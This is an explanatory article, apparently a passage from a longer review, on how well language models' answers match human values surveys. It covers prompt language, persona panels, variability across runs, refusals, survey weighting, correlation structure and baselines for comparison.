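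The gains were largest for countries that differ most from the models' defaults. When the models predicted answers, three of the four improved most for Jordan, and the gains were also large for Kenya, Egypt, Colombia, China and India. GPT-5.4 gained only 0.025 for the United States, 0.018 for Canada and 0.010 for Great Britain. Qwen's predictions for those three countries were worse than its baseline answers, with about a quarter of its answers improving and about 40% getting worse.

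Results varied just as much by topic. GPT-5.4's alignment under prediction was 0.187 on religion and science, more than twice its overall figure, and the questions with the largest improvements included those on belief in God and its importance. Results on trust in institutions, fair elections and corruption improved little or got worse. GPT-5.4 predicted that Indians trust their institutions far more than they do, and it missed the unusually high trust that people in China report.

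Models developed for one region did not predict that region better. Jais, an Arabic model, had an alignment of −0.022 in the three Arab countries, and YandexGPT scored 0.010 in Russia, below all four larger models. Airavata, a Hindi model, scored 0.031 for India, about the same as Claude. However, Jais and YandexGPT have only eight billion parameters, so either their size or their training data could explain their results.

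### Prompt language against a named country

A user who writes in Arabic hints at their background without naming a country. In the study by Wedgwood and colleagues, changing only the language moved two models' answers slightly further from those of the language's speakers and barely moved GPT-5.4's. Durmus and colleagues had also found that translating questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish did almost nothing to bring an earlier model's answers closer to those of the languages' speakers.

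*LLMs and Cultural Values* tests this on more languages. Between November 2024 and April 2025, its researchers gave ten models 63 questionnaire items in 11 languages. Of these items, 39 came from the World Values Survey and 24 from Hofstede's Values Survey Module. The researchers paired each language with one country, and native speakers corrected the translations. The dataset has 332,640 answers. The table gives average correlations between the models' answers and people's.

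| What the correlation compares | Local language, as a human | Local language, as a person from the country | English, as a person from the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, on each World Values Survey question | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Countries, on each Hofstede dimension | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Questions, within each country | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The upper two rows show whether a model gives higher answers for countries whose people give higher answers, for example on the importance of religion. Naming the country in English worked best on this measure, and switching to the local language made the match worse. The bottom row shows whether a model's answers for a country have the same highs and lows across questions as its people's answers. Naming the country improved this match about equally in either language, and more than using the local language without naming the country.

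Even with the better prompts, the models' answers often matched the wrong country. When the models replied in English as an Indian person, their answers correlated at 0.20 with Indians' answers and at 0.72 with Americans'. When they replied as an Arab person, their answers correlated more strongly with Iranians' (0.67) than with Egyptians' (0.48). Whatever the prompt, the answers usually stayed closest to those of people in Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and Japan.

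Liu, Kaneko and Chu reach a more favourable conclusion about prompt language in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025, for AAAI 2026). They asked eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, to state the percentage of people who would choose each option on 144 World Values Survey questions. They compared the answers with survey results from ten countries, using the alignment score of Santurkar and colleagues, where 1 is a perfect match. The table shows averages over the eight models for six of the countries.

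| Country | English, no country | Local language, no country | English persona | Local-language persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| Germany | 0.841 | 0.861 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| Japan | 0.842 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.873 |
| South Korea | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.859 | 0.864 |
| Vietnam | 0.809 | 0.837 | 0.815 | 0.840 |
| Chile | 0.881 | 0.887 | 0.891 | 0.894 |

Liu and colleagues' averages show that adding the local language to a persona consistently helped steer models. The local language alone clearly beat an English persona in Vietnam and Japan, matched it in China and Germany, and did slightly worse in South Korea and Chile. These results do not fully support their claim that matching the language steers models more effectively than existing methods.

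The prompt's language made less difference to GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the study. Its score for China was 0.835 with the plain English prompt, 0.860 with the Chinese prompt and 0.895 with a persona instruction in English. For Germany, it scored 0.883 with the plain English prompt, 0.880 with a German prompt that didn't name the country and 0.913 with the English persona instruction.

The studies disagree on two points. Changing only the prompt language helped in most of Liu and colleagues' tests but hardly at all in Wedgwood and colleagues' tests. Adding the local language to a persona raised scores in Liu and colleagues' tests but weakened the match across countries in *LLMs and Cultural Values*.

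Differences in method may account for much of this. Liu and colleagues told the model to estimate how humans may respond, even when they gave it no persona. A Chinese version of that prompt plausibly narrows "humans" to people who speak Chinese, whereas a plain question mentions no population. The measures also differ. Correlations across countries measure how well a model tells the countries apart. If translation led a model to spread its percentages more realistically in every language, its score would rise for every country, but it would be no better at telling them apart.

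The prompt's language also can't distinguish countries that speak the same language. Liu and colleagues think a Spanish prompt may produce the average opinion of Spanish speakers rather than the average opinion in Chile or Argentina.

Translation can also change the question. The English survey asks about "having casual sex", the German version about sex with frequently changing partners, and the Arabic version about sex outside marriage. Using the official translation makes the comparison with Germans or Egyptians fairer, because they answered that wording, but some of the resulting shift in the model's answers comes from the different question.

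Prompt language also affects models' judgments and advice outside surveys. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports that, when prompted in English rather than Chinese, models judged the same description of depression as more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist.

Liu and colleagues also compared GPT-5's and DeepSeek-R1's answers with survey answers from 2005–2009, 2010–2014 and 2017–2022, using 75 questions asked in all three periods. Both models matched the latest period best. The researchers included only countries whose fit in that period was close to their chosen benchmark, the fit of the average human answer. Choosing countries by their latest results could produce part of this trend.

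### Personas as substitute respondents

If a model can answer as a described person, a researcher could describe thousands of people and survey the model instead of real people. Lisa Argyle and colleagues argued for this in 2023. They gave GPT-3 short life stories, with details such as age, race and party, based on real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. The model's answers reproduced the distribution of opinions reasonably well, and many of the relationships between attitudes.

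In 2024, James Bisbee and colleagues objected that ChatGPT's personas, tested on the same American survey, came close to the real averages but varied too little around them. Relationships between variables often differed from those in the human data. Small changes to the prompt altered the results, and so did repeating the same prompt three months later. Researchers who relied on such data would be too confident in their findings and might be unable to reproduce them after the company updated the model.

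In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, Kim and Cho (2026) tested the idea with newer models and outside the English-speaking world. They took about 8,000 fictional Koreans from a collection by the chip company NVIDIA. The personas' sex, age, occupation, education and region follow official statistics, and a language model wrote their life stories. Gemini 3.5 Flash and K-EXAONE, a model from the Korean company LG, answered as each persona. Kim and Cho compared the answers with those of 8,693 people in the 2024 Korea Media Panel Survey. A full panel from Gemini cost about 25 dollars.

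Most of the comparison is based on eight yes-or-no questions about using services such as generative AI, streaming and social networks. The questions cover habits, so the results may not carry over to values.

| Average error, in percentage points | Gemini 3.5 Flash | K-EXAONE |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population, 2024 | 17.0 | 13.8 |
| Whole population, 2025 | 19.4 | 15.2 |
| Sex-and-age groups, 2024 | 18.3 | 15.1 |
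| The same groups, after correction with 2,598 real respondents | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| The same groups, from those real respondents alone | 3.6 | 3.6 |

An error of 14 points is very large for a panel of this size. On a question that divides a population evenly, a random sample of eight people would be off by about 14 points on average. Adding more personas doesn't help, because the expected squared error of an estimate $\hat p$ has two parts,

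$$E\big[(\hat p-p)^2\big]=b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

and a larger number of respondents $n$ reduces only the second, the random error. The systematic error $b$ is the same for 80 personas as for 8,000.

Both models ranked the services fairly well by popularity, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.91 in 2024, although these figures are imprecise because there were only eight services. The models were much worse at estimating how many people used each service.

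The panels' answers about generative AI also matched 2025 better than 2024. In the survey, 13.7% of people had used it in 2024 and 31.6% in 2025. The panels overestimated the 2024 figure by 26 and 23 points but the 2025 figure by only 7 and 5. The models' training data may include later habits, the life stories may reflect them, or the models may tend to overstate how popular new technology is. Kim and Cho could not separate these explanations.

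Kim and Cho removed most of the error in the persona panels by correcting them with answers from 2,598 survey respondents, but those answers alone gave a better estimate for the rest of the sample. The corrected panels were more accurate only when fewer than roughly 250 to 860 real responses were available, and then by at most 2.3 points. When Kim and Cho applied a correction learned in 2024 to 2025, it was no more accurate than figures from an earlier survey. They conclude that such panels can't replace surveys, though they can help diagnose how models go wrong.

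The Korean results don't directly contradict those of Argyle and colleagues. American voting behaviour is among the most heavily documented subjects in the training data, and a person's party predicts many of their political opinions, while a Korean's age and occupation are weaker predictors of whether they watch short videos.

### Accurate answers and stereotypes

Some personas are caricatures. When *LLMs and Cultural Values* asked about an ideal job from a Dutch perspective, Gemini described running bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. Llama sometimes began its answers as a Russian with "Comrade". Such details don't show that the model's numerical answer is wrong, and a stereotype can even improve accuracy. A model that draws only on Jordan's reputation for piety will come closer to Jordanians' answers on questions about God, the topic where GPT-5.4 gained most.

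A stricter test is whether the model gets the size of a difference right. With Korean personas, Gemini exaggerated the effect of age. Its estimate of streaming use among people in their sixties was 64 points too low. In the 2025 survey, between 77% and 95% of streaming users in every age group watched short videos, but Gemini's figures fell steeply with age. K-EXAONE tended to overstate use in general but showed no comparable age pattern, so using personas doesn't always produce this error.

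The effect of a question's wording can also look like a stereotype. The Korean survey called short videos an "OTT" service, a term that many Koreans associate with subscriptions such as Netflix. When Kim and Cho removed the term and named YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok, the share of Gemini's personas who said they used short videos rose from 32% to 77%. The researchers didn't give both versions to people or check whether the new wording also reduced the age gap.

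Personas can make models' answers to moral questions too similar across countries. *LLMs and Cultural Values* measures differences between countries by dividing the standard deviation of their average answers by the mean. On whether abortion is justifiable, this figure was 0.45 for people and 0.18 for models answering in English as people from those countries. On homosexuality, it was 0.59 for people and 0.29 for models. Part of the gap is because the models gave high ratings for almost every country, which raises the mean and so lowers the figure. But those high ratings are also a sign that the persona hardly changed the models' default answer.

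Models given personas can also get the direction of a group difference wrong. GPT-5.4 predicted that Argentines and Colombians are more optimistic about science than the world average, but they are less optimistic.

Within a group, people also differ more than personas do. On the Korean survey's attitude scales, the standard deviation of Gemini's answers was 71% of the human figure, and that of K-EXAONE's was 85%. Kim and Cho cite a benchmark, based on the World Values Survey and an American survey, in which demographic identity predicted models' answers better than it predicts real people's attitudes. Such a model will give two Korean women of the same age answers that are too similar, even if the average is correct.

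Adding information about real people to a prompt seems to help more than adding demographic detail. Kim and Cho describe earlier work in which personas based on people's own interviews predicted their answers better than personas with only demographic details. Liu and colleagues added a country's real answers to five other questions, which raised the average score for China from 0.836 to 0.860. Scores also rose for most other countries, but not for Germany. Khan and colleagues used optimised prompts that also contained human answers, and the models' responses were much closer to national averages than with a plain instruction. Writing such prompts requires survey data from real people.

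## Whether model answers can be compared with human survey results

Whether they study default answers or persona instructions, researchers finish by calculating how far a model's figures are from a population's. The calculation works on any two sets of numbers, but it is informative only if both describe the same kind of thing. A survey has one answer from each of many people, while a model's figures usually come from many runs of one system.

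### What spread across runs can stand for

Suppose 60% of a country's people agree with a statement, and a model agrees in 60 of 100 runs. Wu and Xiao (2026) point out in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* that the share of people who give an answer and the probability that one person gives it are different quantities, even when the numbers are equal.

When 60% of people agree with a survey item, a second interview would show whether their views are fixed. If 60% of people always agree and 40% always disagree, everyone gives the same answer twice. If every person is undecided and agrees with a probability of 0.6, only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% repeat their answer. Real populations are somewhere in between. Independent runs of a model with the same prompt always behave like the undecided population, because nothing links one run to the next. So if 40 of 100 runs disagree,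 those 40 are not a minority with its own views.

The spread of a model's answers still shows how much replies would vary if many users asked the same question. If the prompt asks the model to predict a population's answers, a researcher can also treat the model's probabilities as a forecast and check them against that population's actual answers.

A model's answers usually vary too little across repeated runs to stand in for human disagreement. *CogGym* (2026), a benchmark that compares models with people on cognitive tasks, measured this variation. GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the human variability, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38%, Gemma 4 14% and Claude Opus 10%. If each model's answers represented a population, these four populations would differ greatly in how much their members disagree.

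Researchers can instead give each run a different persona, so that differences between runs represent differences between people. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) explains that this assumes each run is a random draw from the people who fit the description. If that were true, a persona would predict the model's answers only about as well as it predicts real people's answers.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gives an example where the comparison fails. Its researchers described 30 real respondents to 31 models and ran each description 20 times. On an item about attitudes to change, nearly every model gave almost the same answer in all 20 runs for a given person. The correlation between a persona's average answer and the real person's answer averaged only 0.05 across models and was 0.26 for the best model. One model's overall average was 1.99, very close to the human 2.07, but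 its personas barely differed from one another, with a standard deviation of 0.07 between them.

According to the Pew Research Center, which has tried simulating survey answers with AI for its own learning, studies have found that AI estimates of public opinion understate how much people disagree with one another.

### Interviews, refusals, weights and dates

Human and model answers are also collected differently. Most World Values Survey respondents speak to an interviewer, who records each answer as a number, and some may soften an unpopular opinion in front of a stranger. A model receives the questions as text, often reworded, and usually gets only those suitable for a model. Libovický's prompts, for example, cover about half of the questionnaire.

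Missing answers are hard to compare even between groups of people. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), "no answer" includes people who skip a question online and people who tell a telephone interviewer that they don't know. If the survey offers "not sure" as an option, "no answer" covers only people who skip the question online or refuse to answer it by telephone. If a researcher gives a model a "don't know" option and compares its answers with a survey that didn't offer one, the model has been asked a different question from the people.

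Dropping the questions that models refuse can change the result. Wightman and colleagues found refusal rates from 0.8% for Mistral Large to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 on the European Social Survey. To compare all ten models on the same questions, they dropped eight questions that at least one model had refused in all 20 runs. Two of the eight were also the questions people skipped most, one asking where they stand between left and right (14.9% gave no answer) and the other asking how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment (13.2%). Dropping the eight questions lowered GPT-5.5's average score from 0.607 to 0.581 but barely changed Claude Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.5's drop of 0.026 is about two-thirds of the gap the researchers found between people living comfortably and those in the greatest financial difficulty.

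Surveys also weight responses, which has no equivalent in a set of model runs. Suppose graduates make up 40% of a sample but 20% of adults, and 80% of graduates agree with a statement, compared with 50% of everyone else. The raw share is 62% and the weighted share is 56%, so a model's answers could match one figure but not the other. When combining results from several countries, Wightman and colleagues weighted people within each country but did not weight countries by population, so that the largest ones would not dominate the results.

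The date of the survey matters because opinions change, but telling the model the date does not reliably solve this problem. Wu and Xiao had a model predict how Americans answered in September 2017 when asked whether men and women are similar in their workplace abilities. Its predictions became considerably worse when the prompt gave the dates and asked for answers from that period.

A model's close match with an old survey could also partly be recall. Wightman and colleagues think models have very likely memorised World Values Survey questions and published results, which was one reason they used the European Social Survey, with answers from 2023 and 2024.

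### One model's distance from Americans

Libovický tested how much the method alone can change a comparison. The test used four small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3 from Meta, Mistral from France, Qwen 2.5 from China, and EuroLLM, which specialises in European languages. Each model answered 143 prompts in English, German and Czech. Libovický compared the answers with those of people in the United States, Britain, Czechia and Germany, and in two culturally distant countries, Iran and China.

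Libovický tested one prompt that asked only for a number and another that told the model to justify its answer step by step first. He ran each with both greedy decoding and random sampling. The table gives the squared difference from American averages for the English prompts, with every answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Reasoning first, greedy | Reasoning first, sampled |
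|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

Mistral's distance from Americans is 0.022 when the software picks each token by sampling and 0.188 when it uses greedy decoding, with nothing else changed. The first distance is the same as that between Britons and Czechs. The second is more than twice the distance between Germans and Iranians, who are the furthest apart of the populations in the study at 0.069. Americans and Britons are 0.009 apart on the same questions.

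These figures are easier to picture as square roots. On a ten-point question, 0.022 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.3 points, and 0.188 to about 3.9 points. The difference between Americans and Britons corresponds to about 0.9 points.

The order of the models also changed. Qwen was the closest to Americans when it gave only a number with greedy decoding, and the furthest when it reasoned first. Sampling brought every model closer in both versions of the prompt, but reasoning did not always reduce the distance, and it doubled EuroLLM's when Libovický sampled the answers.

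Greedy decoding probably scores worse partly because it gives a single answer to each question, which will differ from an average over many people. If Americans' answers to a question have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, the average squared distance between a randomly chosen American and the American average is 0.3² = 0.09, ten times the distance between the two countries. Greedy scores of around 0.09 are therefore about what one ordinary American might get, although 0.188 is clearly worse.

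Libovický recommends at least 100 samples for the squared difference to settle. Kullback–Leibler divergence needs several hundred.

### Matching the totals but not the people

Suppose a survey asks two yes-or-no questions, whether religion is important and whether abortion is always wrong. Half of the population says yes to each. Two invented models also say yes to each question half the time.

| Answers | People | Model A | Model B |
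|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 40% | 25% | 50% |
| Yes to religion only | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Yes to abortion only | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| No to both | 40% | 25% | 50% |
| Correlation between the answers | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |

Every measure that takes one question at a time gives both models a perfect score. But the two opinions are unrelated in model A, while in model B everyone is either religious and opposed to abortion or neither. A researcher who wanted to know how many people hold both views would get 25% from model A and 50% from model B, instead of the correct 40%. The totals for each question are consistent with any figure from 0% to 50%.

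Jev is a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer option. Wu and Xiao found that it closely matched the overall result for one question in the 2017 survey but greatly exaggerated how strongly answers to that question were related to another answer. In the survey, 63% of people said men and women are similar in their workplace abilities, and the model predicted 61%. Among men who had described themselves as having traditional values, 56% said so, but the model predicted 16%.

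Researchers also had the model build sets of three answers, using each predicted answer to help predict the next. In both cases they tested, swapping the order in which the model predicted the second and third answers gave a different population. No single population could have produced both sets of results, and a researcher can discover this inconsistency without any survey data.

### Self-correlation distance

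Libovický's comparison of two tables of correlations between questions, one for people and one for the model's conversations, puts a figure on this kind of mismatch, called the self-correlation distance. If $c^{H}_{ij}$ is the correlation between questions $i$ and $j$ in people and $c^{M}_{ij}$ the one in the model, then, up to a scaling factor, the distance is

$$D\propto\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\left(c^{M}_{ij}-c^{H}_{ij}\right)^2}$$

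In the invented example, model A is 0.6 away from people on its one pair of questions and model B is 0.4 away.

The structural distances between the six human populations range from 0.64 to 0.95. Mistral with reasoning and sampling matched American averages more closely than any other setup, but its structural distance from Americans was 1.62. Llama 3 with the same method was much further from the American averages (0.059, compared with 0.022 for Mistral) but closer to Americans in structure, at 1.29.

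The size of the correlations explains much of Mistral's result. Libovický summarises that size in one number for each table, which is near zero when answers are mostly unrelated. The number was 1.66 for Americans and 2.80 for Mistral. Mistral's conversations were thus more like model B, with answers more strongly correlated than the Americans' answers, especially on social and political attitudes.

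A model whose answers were all unrelated to one another would be about 1.66 away from Americans, since only the American correlations would be left in the formula. This figure is approximate because the published tables and distances do not seem to be on exactly the same scale. Mistral's distance of 1.62 is hardly better, and Qwen's distance of 2.13 when it gave only a number is worse.

A model's answers may be overly consistent because it has a rigid worldview, because it repeats numbers it gave earlier in the same conversation, or because it favors high numbers throughout one conversation and low numbers throughout another. Libovický did not vary the order of the questions or reverse the scales, which could have helped to separate these causes.

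Llama 3 did fall within the human range when it gave only a number, at a distance of 0.93 from the Chinese respondents. But both sets of correlations were weak, which makes a small distance easier to get. The models are also small and several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones. The difference between averages and structure probably matters for any model, since a model can match the average human answers without matching the relationships between them.

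### Persona instructions against fine-tuning

Training models on text from particular groups might help repair the structure. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with persona instructions, using Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. The persona prompts tell the model to answer as a member of one of ten groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives. The trained version, OpinionGPT, adds a separately trained component to the model for each group. The training text comes from Reddit forums where members of the group answer questions, such as AskAGerman.

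Both versions answered 193 World Values Survey questions 500 times for each group. Reversing the order of the answer options shifted the average answer by about a fifth of the scale, so the researchers reversed the order in half of the runs.

They measured how closely answers to single questions matched, using a distance from 0 to 1. To compare the relationships between questions, they calculated each group's average answer to each question and correlated these averages between questions across the ten groups. They then measured how similar the resulting correlation table was to the survey's. They did the same for survey data with the group averages shuffled, and for two random halves of the real respondents.

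| Measure | Persona instruction | Fine-tuned | Shuffled survey | Two halves of the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance on single questions | 0.219 | 0.198 | | |
| Similarity of correlations between questions | 0.158 | 0.090 | −0.004 | 0.999 |
| Similarity of correlations between 12 topics | 0.240 | −0.018 | 0.001 | 0.997 |

Fine-tuning matched better on single questions, while persona instructions matched better on relationships. Williams and colleagues suggest that ten separately trained components may diverge, whereas persona instructions use the same model for all ten groups. However, both methods are much further from 0.999 than from each other.

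Both methods also failed to reproduce how much people's answers vary. Persona instructions made answers too uniform, and when instructed to answer as a liberal, the model gave the same answer in every run on 17 questions. The fine-tuned versions' answers often varied more between runs than answers vary between members of the real group.

These correlations are between group averages, like those behind the Inglehart–Welzel map but unlike Libovický's, so they can't show whether the same people hold two views together. Each is also calculated from only ten groups, and these overlap. A conservative German woman, for example, belongs to at least three of them. A model could fail this test and still get the relationships within each group right, or pass it and get them wrong.

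### What a country average hides

These comparisons usually use countries as the unit because the published data makes that easy. Wightman and colleagues instead compared each model with 50,116 individuals, so they could calculate how much of the variation in people's closeness to a model depended on where they lived.

Country accounted for 7.3% of the variation in how closely people resembled Mistral Large and 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, with the other models in between. So even for Claude Opus 4.6, more than 70% of the variation was between people in the same country. Fifteen characteristics, including education, income, religion and age, explained about as much as country or somewhat less. Country and these characteristics together explained between 27.8% and 42.8%, depending on the model. That is a lot for survey data, but most of the variation was still unexplained.

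The statement that a model resembles Swedes more than Bulgarians is true only on average, and many individual Bulgarians will match the model better than many Swedes do.

Some of the social differences are hard to separate from geography. Protestants matched the models about 0.05 better than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians, but Protestants and Orthodox Christians mostly live in different parts of Europe. A statistical model given only the 15 characteristics picked the right country out of 30 for 35% of respondents.

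Averaging over models can hide as much variation as averaging over people. On average across the ten models, the match was worst for the youngest and oldest generations, but individual models had quite different age patterns.

Wightman and colleagues also resampled the runs and respondents to test how far the results depended on them. The models' overall scores changed noticeably, but the differences between groups of people stayed much the same. They conclude that a specific score means little by itself. A claim that a model fits people with degrees better than people without them is more reliable than a claim that its alignment with Europe is 0.61.

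### Answers near the global middle

A model can also appear to match a country well merely because that country's human scores are near the middle. Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, had ten models from 2023 and 2024, half American and half Chinese, answer Hofstede's 24 questions as an average person from each of 20 countries, in 20 languages. The models' scores for all 20 countries clustered near the middle of nearly every dimension, while the published human scores were far apart.

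Measured by plain distance from the human scores, India was the best-matched country. But India is close to the average of the 20 countries, so a model that gives everyone a middling culture will be close to India without knowing anything about it. Sukiennik and colleagues therefore divide a country's own distance from the global average by the model's distance from the country:

$$\text{deviation ratio}=\frac{\text{distance of the country from the global average}}{\text{distance of the model from the country}}$$

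The ratio was 1.99 for the United States, 1.13 for Germany, 1.02 for India, 0.87 for China and 0.59 for Bangladesh.

A respondent that ignored the country and always gave the global average would score exactly 1, because the two distances would be the same. Only five of the 20 countries were above 1: the United States, Germany, Japan, India and Spain. For the other 15, the models' answers as people from the country were further from the real answers than the global average was. For Bangladesh, they were about 1.7 times as far away.

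The result depends partly on Hofstede's scoring, in which researchers add a constant to each dimension's score to put the scores in a convenient range. If the published scores and the models' scores use different constants, the models may look closer to some countries than they really are, and farther from others. Different constants would not explain why the models' scores for different countries are so close together, since adding a constant moves them all equally.

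Newer evidence suggests that the problem persists. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared one multilingual model's moral judgments with the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The model's answers varied with the language of the prompt, but not in a way that preserved the moral differences between countries.

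### Baselines for a comparison

A model's distance from a population is easier to judge alongside the distances between human populations. Mistral's distance from Americans, for example, would mean little without the distance between Americans and Britons. Comparing two random halves of the same survey, as Williams and colleagues did, shows how good a match could possibly be. Human distributions should also be calculated from all the available data. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark based partly on the World Values Survey, the models answered for about 100 respondents per question, but the researchers always used the full data for the human distributions.

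Researchers also need to know how a model without opinions would score. Suppose people's answers to a five-point question are spread evenly over the options, and similarity is scored from 0 for opposite ends of the scale to 1 for identical answers. Compared with individuals in this population, a model that answers at random scores 0.60 on average, the same as another person from the population. A model that always answers 3 scores 0.70, so it appears to resemble people more than they resemble each other.

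Real answers are rarely so even, but scores in this range are common. In Wightman and colleagues' study, six of the ten models scored between 0.58 and 0.61. The researchers calculated how a model that always chose the midpoint would score with each social group. They found that midpoint answers could affect some of the differences between groups but did not explain the main ones.

When a model answers for a particular country, the baseline to beat is the average of all countries. A study can report how often the model's answer was closer than this average to the country's actual survey result. This takes no extra prompts, since the survey data already contains the average.

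Another way to judge a prediction is by how many real people a survey would need to match its accuracy. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) applies this measure to models that estimate the share of people who choose each answer. Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were as accurate as a sample of about 23 respondents, and those of Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, were as accurate as a sample of about 7. On a question that divides people evenly, a random sample of 23 has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a sample of 1,200.

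Asking more models adds little information. After a statistical adjustment of the estimates, all 16 models together were as informative as 22.7 human respondents, and the best model alone was as informative as 21.7. The models tend to make the same errors, so a second model's answer adds much less information than a second person's.
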